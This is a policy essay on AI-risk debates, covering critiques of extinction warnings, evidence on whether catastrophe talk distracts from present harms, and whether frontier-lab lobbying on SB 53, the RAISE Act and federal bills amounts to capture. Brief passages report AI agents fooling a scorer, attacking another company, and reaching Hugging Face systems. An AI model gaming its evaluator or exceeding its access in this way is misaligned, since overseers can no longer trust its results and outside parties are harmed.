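Engineers also analyse accidents that have never happened. A new reactor has no record of meltdowns to estimate a failure rate from, so they examine how its parts could fail together. Nobody can yet do this well for a general-purpose model. Khlaaf can conclude that companies shouldn't put such a model in charge of anything critical, and someone who fears extinction can agree. They disagree about what to do if a model reaches critical systems without being put in charge of them, as OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face.

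Learning from failure is also harder when the worst failure might be final. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* cites aviation, where decades of failures turned basic inspections into strict rules, in reply to people who say present methods won't work on superintelligence. Aviation could improve this way because each crash left people alive to investigate it. The answer for AI may be to investigate survivable failures thoroughly. METR wants companies to log incidents of AI misbehaviour and let independent researchers examine the worst, which is ordinary practice in the industries Khlaaf holds up as examples.

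### El Louadi's charge of ideological distraction

Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis makes a harsher attack in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (December 2025). He argues that warnings of existential risk depend on AI improving itself, becoming superintelligent and then turning out to have lethal aims. He says that none of this has happened in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", and that fear of it serves mainly as an "ideological distraction" from surveillance and concentrated power.

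His narrowest claim still stands, because no AI has improved itself in a sustained way without people, and none has shown aims that are both lethal and impossible to correct. The broader claim that people control every relevant step has become much weaker. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. METR found in November that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models now help build their successors, but human researchers still choose the goals and pay for the computers, so this is not yet Good's intelligence explosion.

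El Louadi also argued that progress was smooth and becoming more expensive. His evidence was poor even in 2025. He calculated his "observed" line of progress by feeding the growth in compute into a formula that assumes smooth improvement, so the line could hardly have shown a sudden acceleration. To show diminishing returns, he noted that annual gains on a well-known multiple-choice test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But a model that already answers most questions correctly has few points left to gain. On METR's measure, which has no upper limit, progress has sped up. In March 2025 METR put the doubling time over the previous six years at about seven months, almost twice the latest figure. More money could explain the acceleration just as well as self-improvement could.

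The paper described current models as lacking "autonomous strategic awareness" and cited their habit of flattering users as evidence of deference. Seven months later, hundreds of agents worked out how they thought a scorer would judge them, divided up the work of fooling it, and attacked another company in the process. Their behavior was strategic and not deferential, whether or not it counts as awareness.

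El Louadi is right that a few firms control most compute, but his table's figure of 90% for four firms is well above Epoch AI's estimate of 71% for five. He also repeats a description of AI chips as "digital lettuce" that soon loses its value, though rents for Nvidia's older H100 chips have risen. Even a severe crash in AI shares would not show that the technology was harmless, because a technology can stay in use after its shares collapse, as railways did in the 1840s.

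Sixty years without an intelligence explosion is also weaker evidence against the idea than it sounds, because I. J. Good expected one only after machines could design better machines than people could. No computer came close to that in 1985, so believers and sceptics would both have expected no explosion that year. The absence of an explosion starts to matter as evidence when AI can do much of the work of AI research, which is roughly now.

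El Louadi accepts that his data can't rule out a later acceleration. He recommends assigning a low probability to near-term catastrophe until there is "concrete, replicable evidence of the required capabilities and failure modes". By his own test, the events of 2026 justify a higher estimate than he gave, though they don't show how much higher. His accusation of distraction needs separate evidence.

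## Whether talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms

El Louadi's accusation, like Lennard's, implies that people would do more about present harms if they heard less about extinction. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gave the usual reason for believing this in a 2023 essay that The Wire Science republished. In theory people can attend to both, he wrote, but "money and attention are finite", and the Center for AI Safety's statement called extinction a "priority". He also expected companies to prefer the subject of extinction because acting on it would cost them little, perhaps some vague papers, workshops and donations. Reducing bias or energy use would take staff and money that shareholders would rather keep.

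Limited attention alone doesn't show that talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms, because time spent discussing extinction might otherwise go to football or tax policy rather than discrimination. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps that each need evidence. Talk of catastrophe has to cause something, such as more investment in AI or more prominence for technology executives, and that effect has to reduce work on present harms. Even the first step is doubtful for investment, since the AI investment boom began before the well-known warnings of 2023.

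The claim that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms would be hard to defend if concern, news coverage, laws and funding for those harms held steady or grew as such talk increased, unless its defenders could show that they would otherwise have grown faster. The answer may also differ by audience, because voters can worry about both kinds of harm at once, while newspapers have limited front-page space.

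### The public: Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the best direct test of the claim about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. Nobody took part twice.

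Participants in three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate risks, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of effects tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

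| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
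| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks. Of the seven effects on immediate risks, only one was negative.

In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed significance. The third study was larger and asked each participant about every risk instead of one chosen at random, and the drop disappeared. A rough calculation from its published figures gives a plausible range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the change, which excludes a drop as large as the second study's. Participants also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

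A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concluded from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention from present ones. Her caution is justified, because people can rate every danger highly, whereas crowding out concerns what they do when they have to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and petition signatures, which come closer to forcing a choice, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

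Reading five headlines once is also very different from following the news for years. By February 2024 the control group had already lived through the pause letter, the extinction statement and Bletchley Park, so the experiments measured the effect of a little more exposure. Repeated coverage might have a different effect, particularly if it keeps other subjects out of the news altogether.

A longer encounter can have a bigger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk and discussion at Harvard, where the median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. People who go to such a talk are not typical, and the published results concern existential risk, so they don't show whether anyone left caring less about discrimination. *The next media‑fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers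 and colleagues, 2025) used a better design for studying long exposure, surveying the same Dutch sample repeatedly and linking the answers to news coverage of ChatGPT. The same method could test whether heavy readers of extinction stories lose interest in other harms. No independent team seems to have replicated Hoes and Gilardi's experiments yet.

### The public: polls in 2026

Americans' worries about AI have mostly risen together. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity grew from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reported that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities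 rose from 56% to 70%, and the share who feared for their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%.

Opposition to data centres grew even faster. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) put it at 61% that summer, 12 points higher than four months earlier. Views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed over the same period, which suggests that people were reacting to construction near their homes rather than turning against AI in general. The chief executives' warnings in September didn't end the opposition. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a majority for each view in its title.

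In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others. If 73% are concerned about human survival and 70% expect fewer jobs, at least 43% must hold both views (73 + 70 − 100). This is only approximate because the polls were six months apart. The overlap also doesn't show that one worry encourages the other. If the two were unrelated, about 51% would hold both (0.73 × 0.70), and a smaller overlap would mean that people concerned about human survival were less likely than others to expect job losses.

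To find out whether fear of catastrophe draws attention from present harms, a pollster would have to ask people about jobs, privacy and data centres, then compare the answers of those who fear extinction with the answers of those who don't. Even then, a general distrust of technology could explain why someone worried about both extinction and present harms. Comparisons between polls also need care. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that 37% chose a middle answer when Pew offered one, so a change in the options can look like a change of opinion.

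Some campaigners who fear extinction have concluded that talking about it is a poor way to get the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They recommend campaigning on everyday harms to build support for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They also argue that people become defensive when reminded of death. If so, talk of extinction might discourage some people from acting on AI without changing how worried they say they are. Ratings like Hoes and Gilardi's would not capture this effect.

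The evidence suggests that talk of catastrophe does not crowd out the public's stated concern about present harms. Fear of extinction and worry about jobs and data centres grew at the same time, and the experiments found no consistent trade-off.

### The press

Existential risk makes up a small part of news coverage of AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported harmful effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of them. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and invasions of privacy, in 32.9%. An article could count in several categories.

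Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries of harms by hand, agreeing almost perfectly, and OpenAI's GPT-4o then sorted the rest. The model was much less reliable, putting about 15% of the hand-sorted summaries in plainly wrong categories. Allaham and colleagues reported results for only the six of their twelve categories where GPT-4o found at least 70% of the relevant cases. The categories they left out include risks to do with structure and power, the critics' main subject, so the study can't show whether extinction stories outnumbered stories about concentrated power.

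It does give the critics some support on the environment, which appeared in only 1.9% of articles. Nearly four times as many were on existential risk. The sample ends before the large American protests against data centres, so the proportions may be very different now.

The choice of risk categories can greatly affect measures of news coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, used a classification that puts extinction in the same category as ordinary malfunctions. That category appeared in 20% of American articles. Within it, right-wing outlets discussed the end of humanity, while left-wing outlets wrote about weak safeguards in ChatGPT. Discrimination appeared in 36% of articles from right-wing outlets, more than in any other group, but some of those articles complained that AI was biased against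 conservatives. A count of "discrimination" stories can therefore include many that are not about the kind of discrimination Timnit Gebru writes about.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) looked at the lesson each story seemed to teach instead of counting risks. North American stories emphasized exploitation, greed and bias, familiar themes of the critics, more than stories from China, India and the Middle East did. But North American news is negative in general, and its articles about AI were less likely to be negative (33%) than its articles about other topics (41%).

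Industry announcements may take more space from coverage of present harms than talk of extinction does. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study in which nearly 60% of British articles about AI were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements. Even without any talk of extinction, a journalist who rewrites a press release has less time to investigate a hospital's algorithm.

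To test for displacement, researchers would need to track stories about catastrophe and stories about present harms from month to month, and none of these studies did. They should also count articles, not just shares of coverage. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 privacy stories among 1,000 about AI in one year, and 150 among 3,000 the next. Privacy's share halves, even though the paper runs 50% more stories about it. Actual coverage of AI rose about tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. The evidence shows that extinction did not dominate press coverage of AI's harms up to late 2024, but it does not show whether extinction took space from stories about the environment or concentrated power.

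### Legislators

Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from immediate problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

American states have passed far more laws about AI's present harms than about catastrophic risks. Stanford University's AI Index counted 49 state laws related to AI in 2023 and 131 in 2024, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted around 100 measures in 2025. That makes about 280 in total, though the two organisations count differently. Only two state laws from those years, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were mainly about catastrophic risks from frontier models, and both came in late 2025. Illinois passed a third in July 2026. Many of the other laws dealt with deepfakes,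 and some regulated particular decisions. For example, California stopped health insurers from letting an algorithm alone deny care, and Illinois banned discriminatory uses of AI in hiring.

These totals overstate how much legislators have done about present harms, since some of the laws only set up a committee or promote AI. California is a better test because its legislature spent much of 2024 arguing about SB 1047, the most prominent bill on catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September but said he had signed 17 others on generative AI in the previous 30 days, many about deepfakes, transparency and actors' likenesses. The following year he signed SB 53 and a law on companion chatbots, but vetoed a bill to limit automated discipline and dismissal at work. Critics could reasonably say these decisions show the wrong priorities, though Newsom said he vetoed the workplace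 bill because it was too broad.

At the federal level, the two concerns have both gained and lost ground together. Biden's 2023 executive order covered both discrimination and dangerous models, and Trump revoked the whole order. In March 2025 Wired reported that the government had removed references to both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to researchers working with the AI Safety Institute. The only major federal law of the period on a particular AI harm, the Take It Down Act, concerns intimate images.

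The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also deals mostly with present harms. It bans social scoring and some uses of facial recognition, and it regulates AI in hiring, lending and policing. Only a handful of its 113 articles are specifically about systemic risks from the most capable models. Legislators added those articles while negotiating over the Commission's 2021 proposal. In the same negotiations they added a ban on software said to read emotions at work or in school, which the AI Now Institute had also wanted. Protections against present harms therefore grew in the same years that catastrophe got more political attention. Other European laws of 2024 restrict the automated management of gig workers and criminalise sexual deepfakes.

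The timetable has been less favourable to action on present harms. Rules for the largest models began to apply in August 2025. Three months later, the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, which were due in August 2026. It blamed missing technical standards and the burden on business. Neither reason concerns extinction, but the delay would still make people facing biased hiring software wait longer for protection.

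Britain provides the clearest case of an official body turning away from a present harm. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks. This is the kind of example that would support Lennard's argument. But the government presented the change as a matter of national security, and it also gave the institute a team to work on crimes such as fraud and child abuse. Other regulators remained responsible for discrimination.

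A count of laws shows that talk of extinction did not generally crowd out laws on present harms in the American states or the EU, though a narrower version of the claim may be true of Britain's institute. The count can't show what legislatures would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### Funders

The best-known critics raised more money after the warnings of 2023. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, which raised its annual support from about $330,000 to $550,000. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, grew from roughly $114,000 a year to $443,000. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so Ford may have begun considering some of these grants before the extinction statement.

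Later commitments were much larger. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, including the protection of workers and civil rights. In October 2025 a group of ten, again including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years through an initiative called Humanity AI.

Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety by mid-2023, according to a tally by the writer Stephen McAleese. That total covers several years, so the $100 million a year that Humanity AI promised is at least comparable. The comparison is rough because Humanity AI also funds work on education and culture, while the Open Philanthropy figure excludes its later grants, AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, and government funding. Britain alone put £100 million into the taskforce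 that became its AI Safety Institute. Catastrophe-focused work may well have received more money in total, but that wouldn't prove that it took money from work on present harms.

Whether money spent on existential risk could have gone to work on present harms depends on the funder. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, might never have funded DAIR, and the Ford Foundation was unlikely to fund MIRI. It is more plausible that one cause takes resources from the other when both depend on the same source, such as a government's research budget or the small number of doctoral students with the right skills.

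*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, makes a similar distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction among individuals, but not as evidence about whether funding, expertise or regulators' attention is diverted. Known grants from private foundations suggest that funding has grown for work on both catastrophic risks and present harms. Nobody has yet made the comparison that would settle the question for public research money and scientists' careers.

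## Whether large firms gain from rules aimed at catastrophe

Even if talk of catastrophe doesn't detract from work on present harms, it could still lead to laws that favor the largest companies. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a recent version of this charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. He recalls that the heads of several American cigarette companies met in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He thinks AI companies do the opposite, emphasizing future dangers so heavily that discrimination and deepfakes look minor and only the makers of AI seem able to control the technology.

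Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. The European Commission's documents of 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but in a September 2023 speech its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules that companies had accepted in America. He says she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act a few months later, but the Commission's proposal to postpone the rules on hiring and lending came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech. He also considers it significant that no executive who signed the 2023 pause letter paused, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed it.

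He points out that even the nuclear industry always played down the chance of disaster. If no other industry has tried to profit by saying its product might kill everyone, some AI executives may be saying so because they believe it.

In remarks on the AI Now Institute's website, Amba Kak said that the public is now so wary of AI that companies can't oppose every rule, and that their next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat".

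### What the argument predicts

A rule can benefit a large company if it costs rivals a larger share of their revenue. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 1% for one that takes in $500 million, while a start-up with sales of $5 million would have to close. If large firms are using fear of catastrophe to gain this advantage, we would expect them to support rules aimed at catastrophe, and we would expect those rules to burden small rivals and displace stricter rules.

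Kak's account doesn't need the middle step. A company that helps to write a law might make it so weak that it burdens nobody.

Companies' statements and lobbying also differ in how well they support the capture argument. An executive risks nothing by calling for regulation in general. When a company opposes a binding bill, that suggests it expects to lose by it, whatever its chief executive has told a Senate hearing. Efforts to weaken a bill are harder to interpret, because the company may want a law that is cheaper to comply with or may have found a badly drafted clause. The capture argument is best supported when a large company backs a specific, binding rule that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

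### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

OpenAI was trying to weaken the EU's AI Act two months before it released ChatGPT. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) obtained a seven-page paper that the company sent to European officials in September 2022. The draft law placed strict duties, including human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. One amendment would have put AI in that class if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. OpenAI asked officials to scrap the amendment and argued that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although customers might put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google also wanted the heaviest duties to fall on companies that apply a model to a risky task, which are often smaller than the company that built it.

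The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left the amendment out. It set a shorter list of duties for powerful general models, such as assessing risks and disclosing the use of copyrighted training material. OpenAI said it had supported this separate category. The Parliament also exempted systems that only help a person decide, much as OpenAI had wanted. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its views. Much larger companies were asking for similar things, so nobody can say how much OpenAI's paper mattered.

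Lighter rules did replace stricter ones here, and moving duties from the builders of models to their customers could well have hurt small firms. But OpenAI won these changes by telling officials, six months before the pause letter, that its products were useful and its existing precautions were good enough, without warning of extinction. The final Act then gave extra duties to the developers of the most capable models, including OpenAI.

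### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener aimed at preventing catastrophe. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more computing power than any known model had. Their developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and be able to shut it down in an emergency.

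Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, recorded where the companies stood that August. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and OpenAI told Wiener that the federal government should handle serious AI risks. Microsoft was officially neutral but preferred a national law. Anthropic offered its support if Wiener made large changes, above all to let developers design their own safety plans and to penalize developers for inadequate ones only after a disaster. After he accepted many of its requests, Anthropic said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk backed the bill, though it would have applied to his company xAI.

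Opponents of SB 1047 said that it would crush small companies. "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die," wrote Meta's Yann LeCun. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz presented itself as the defender of "little tech", although its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board and the firm had invested in OpenAI. Lovely replied that a start-up that could spend $100 million on training a model could afford to test it. LeCun's worry makes more sense for start-ups that build on models others give away, because Meta might have stopped giving its models away if it could be held responsible for what other people did with them. Wiener had amended the bill to make clear that the shutdown requirement did not cover models already released this way.

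Opponents of SB 1047 also used the cigarette companies' argument, which Kayser-Bril says the AI industry has abandoned. Zoe Lofgren, a congresswoman who represents much of Silicon Valley, called the bill premature because the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She has taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology companies and investors. TechNet, a trade group whose members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, wanted California to wait for national standards.

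Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, as most of the largest companies had asked. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove equally dangerous, and ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He therefore rejected the bill partly because it spared small developers.

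### How SB 53 and the RAISE Act became weaker

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. The bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists Anthropic among the supporters, along with unions, civil-society organisations and AI safety groups. Two business groups opposed the bill, and TechNet and two others would accept it only with amendments. OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted comparable federal or European commitments. The final text partly allows this by letting a state agency recognise federal rules that meet certain conditions.

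New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating a weaker version. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. The New York figures below come from two law firms' summaries, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

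| Law | Provision | Earlier text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Who counts as a large developer | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| SB 53 | Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| SB 53 | Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| RAISE | Who counts as a large developer | Compute costs above $5 million for one model and $100 million in total | Revenue above $500 million |
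| RAISE | Fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| RAISE | Fine for later violations | $30 million | $3 million |

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes, so the fines are unlikely to matter much to it.

Neither law sets a level of safety that a model must meet. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and not mislead anyone about it, but the committee's analysis notes that the law "does not prescribe any particular standards". A company can therefore comply with a modest framework, which is good evidence for Kak's view that companies have put themselves in control. Anthropic had published such a framework in 2023, which made the law easy for it to support. But OpenAI and Google had frameworks too, so Anthropic gained little over its main rivals.

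Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act as a member of the New York State Assembly, doesn't think the industry is eager for rules. He told Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, that 55 organisations had supported his bill and that the opposition was always the same "small subset of Silicon Valley" that wanted no regulation at all. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final law while asking for a federal one.

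### Who a $500 million threshold covers

Both laws apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are far above that revenue threshold. The threshold includes affiliates' revenue, so Google DeepMind's revenue counts together with Alphabet's, and a rich parent company cannot stay below it by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

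A new laboratory might raise $2 billion from investors and train a model as powerful as Google's, but sell almost nothing. California would require it to publish a short report with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The laboratory would not need a safety framework or a published summary of catastrophic risks. According to Davis Polk, another law firm, New York also reserves its most onerous duties, and the civil enforcement that goes with them, for large developers.

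Airbnb has billions of dollars in revenue, but it would fall outside both laws if it only used Alibaba's Qwen or another company's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models. A hospital with a diagnostic chatbot is therefore exempt, as is a ten-person start-up selling a tool that runs on Claude. DeepSeek's R1 would also be exempt, because DeepSeek trained it with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

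So these laws don't crush small rivals. They may put a medium-sized laboratory at a disadvantage, since the hypothetical $5 million bill would be 0.8% of $600 million in revenue but only 0.01% of $50 billion. Even this effect shrank when California raised its threshold from $100 million. But a revenue test doesn't measure danger. New York's earlier test, based on compute costs, would have covered the new laboratory with no sales, whereas the final law exempts it from the most important duties.

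### Federal law and the states

Companies have also asked Congress to override state laws. A weak national law that cancelled stronger state laws would fit the capture argument's prediction about displacement. According to NOTUS, a Washington news site, Congress rejected two attempts to limit state AI laws in 2025. NOTUS calls "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for blocking those laws. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

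OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules the same month. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the plan gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on the safety measures meant to replace them. It left policymakers to create most of the measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessors. If Congress followed such a plan and overrode state laws first, those laws could end long before the replacement was ready.

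Anthropic answered eight days later with a stricter proposal. Dario Amodei wanted the government to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress shouldn't override state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal, and that states should stay free to regulate matters such as child safety.

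In October, however, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Trahan and Obernolte. He thought Anthropic's bill would arguably make it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that passing it could rule out stronger regulation later. The bill is a very good example for Kak's argument, because Anthropic had done more than any other leading laboratory to support binding rules, yet people who share its fears found its own bill too weak.

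On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other groups asked the Senate for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", compulsory independent audits, and the preservation of strong state laws. The Center for AI Safety's political arm and the Future of Life Institute signed, as did the consumer groups Public Citizen and Consumer Reports. The text they signed calls the risks from advanced AI "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential". Fear of extinction led these groups to demand the public control that critics of the companies also want.

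Congress seems to have moved in their direction. By 4 December it had three serious bills before it. None would override stronger state laws, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls a remarkable shift. Each would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

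Critics expected large firms to seek a licence of that kind after Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he wanted one. By May 2025 he had changed his mind. Gioino recalls that Altman told another Senate committee it would be "disastrous" to require government approval. The MONITOR Act could still favour established companies if the regulator were slow, because a laboratory with many products can wait for a decision more easily than one waiting to release its first model. An exemption for less capable models would protect most small developers, but not a newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

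### Proposals to pace development

The laboratories' proposals to slow down raise a different suspicion, that the leading laboratories want to stop anyone from overtaking them. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. The letter "Pacing the Frontier", signed by individual employees, followed in July. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said that OpenAI, which employed some of the signatories, had helped to shape the letter's language.

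Who would gain from a rule depends on its terms. Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead of another and has to wait 90 days before using its best model to build the next. The other laboratory would catch up if the rule bound only the leader, but the leader would keep its three months if both had to wait. An agreement could also protect a group of leaders from newcomers, for instance by limiting how much compute anyone may use. Competition law normally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and governments would need to ensure that any exception covered only safety.

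Amodei's plan of November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor, compulsory outside testing, and a government power to block risky training, but no general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. That charge now comes from people who want fewer rules as well as people who want more. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Both plans would, at least on paper, restrain the companies that proposed them, while leaving frontier AI in those companies' hands.

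State legislators had asked for a slowdown that would give the companies fewer advantages. On 3 September the legislators who led the drafting of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could verify. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026) said they did not see the agreement as a replacement for government action, but were turning to the companies because AI was likely to advance faster than legislatures could act.

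Companies can also profit from a warning without any new rule. In August 2026 dozens of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, warned that AI-run cyberattacks would soon threaten hospitals and water plants. They asked governments to fund cyber defence and give such institutions access to "capable defensive AI", which several of the signatories sell. JB Branch of Public Citizen, quoted in Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, didn't deny that the attacks were a real danger, but said that a threat serious enough to need urgent public help also justified binding rules on the companies.

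### Lobbying and election spending

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly twice as much. These figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in previous years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. That is slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in the first half. The totals don't show what each company asked for, and Anthropic's include lobbying for rules that some of the others opposed.

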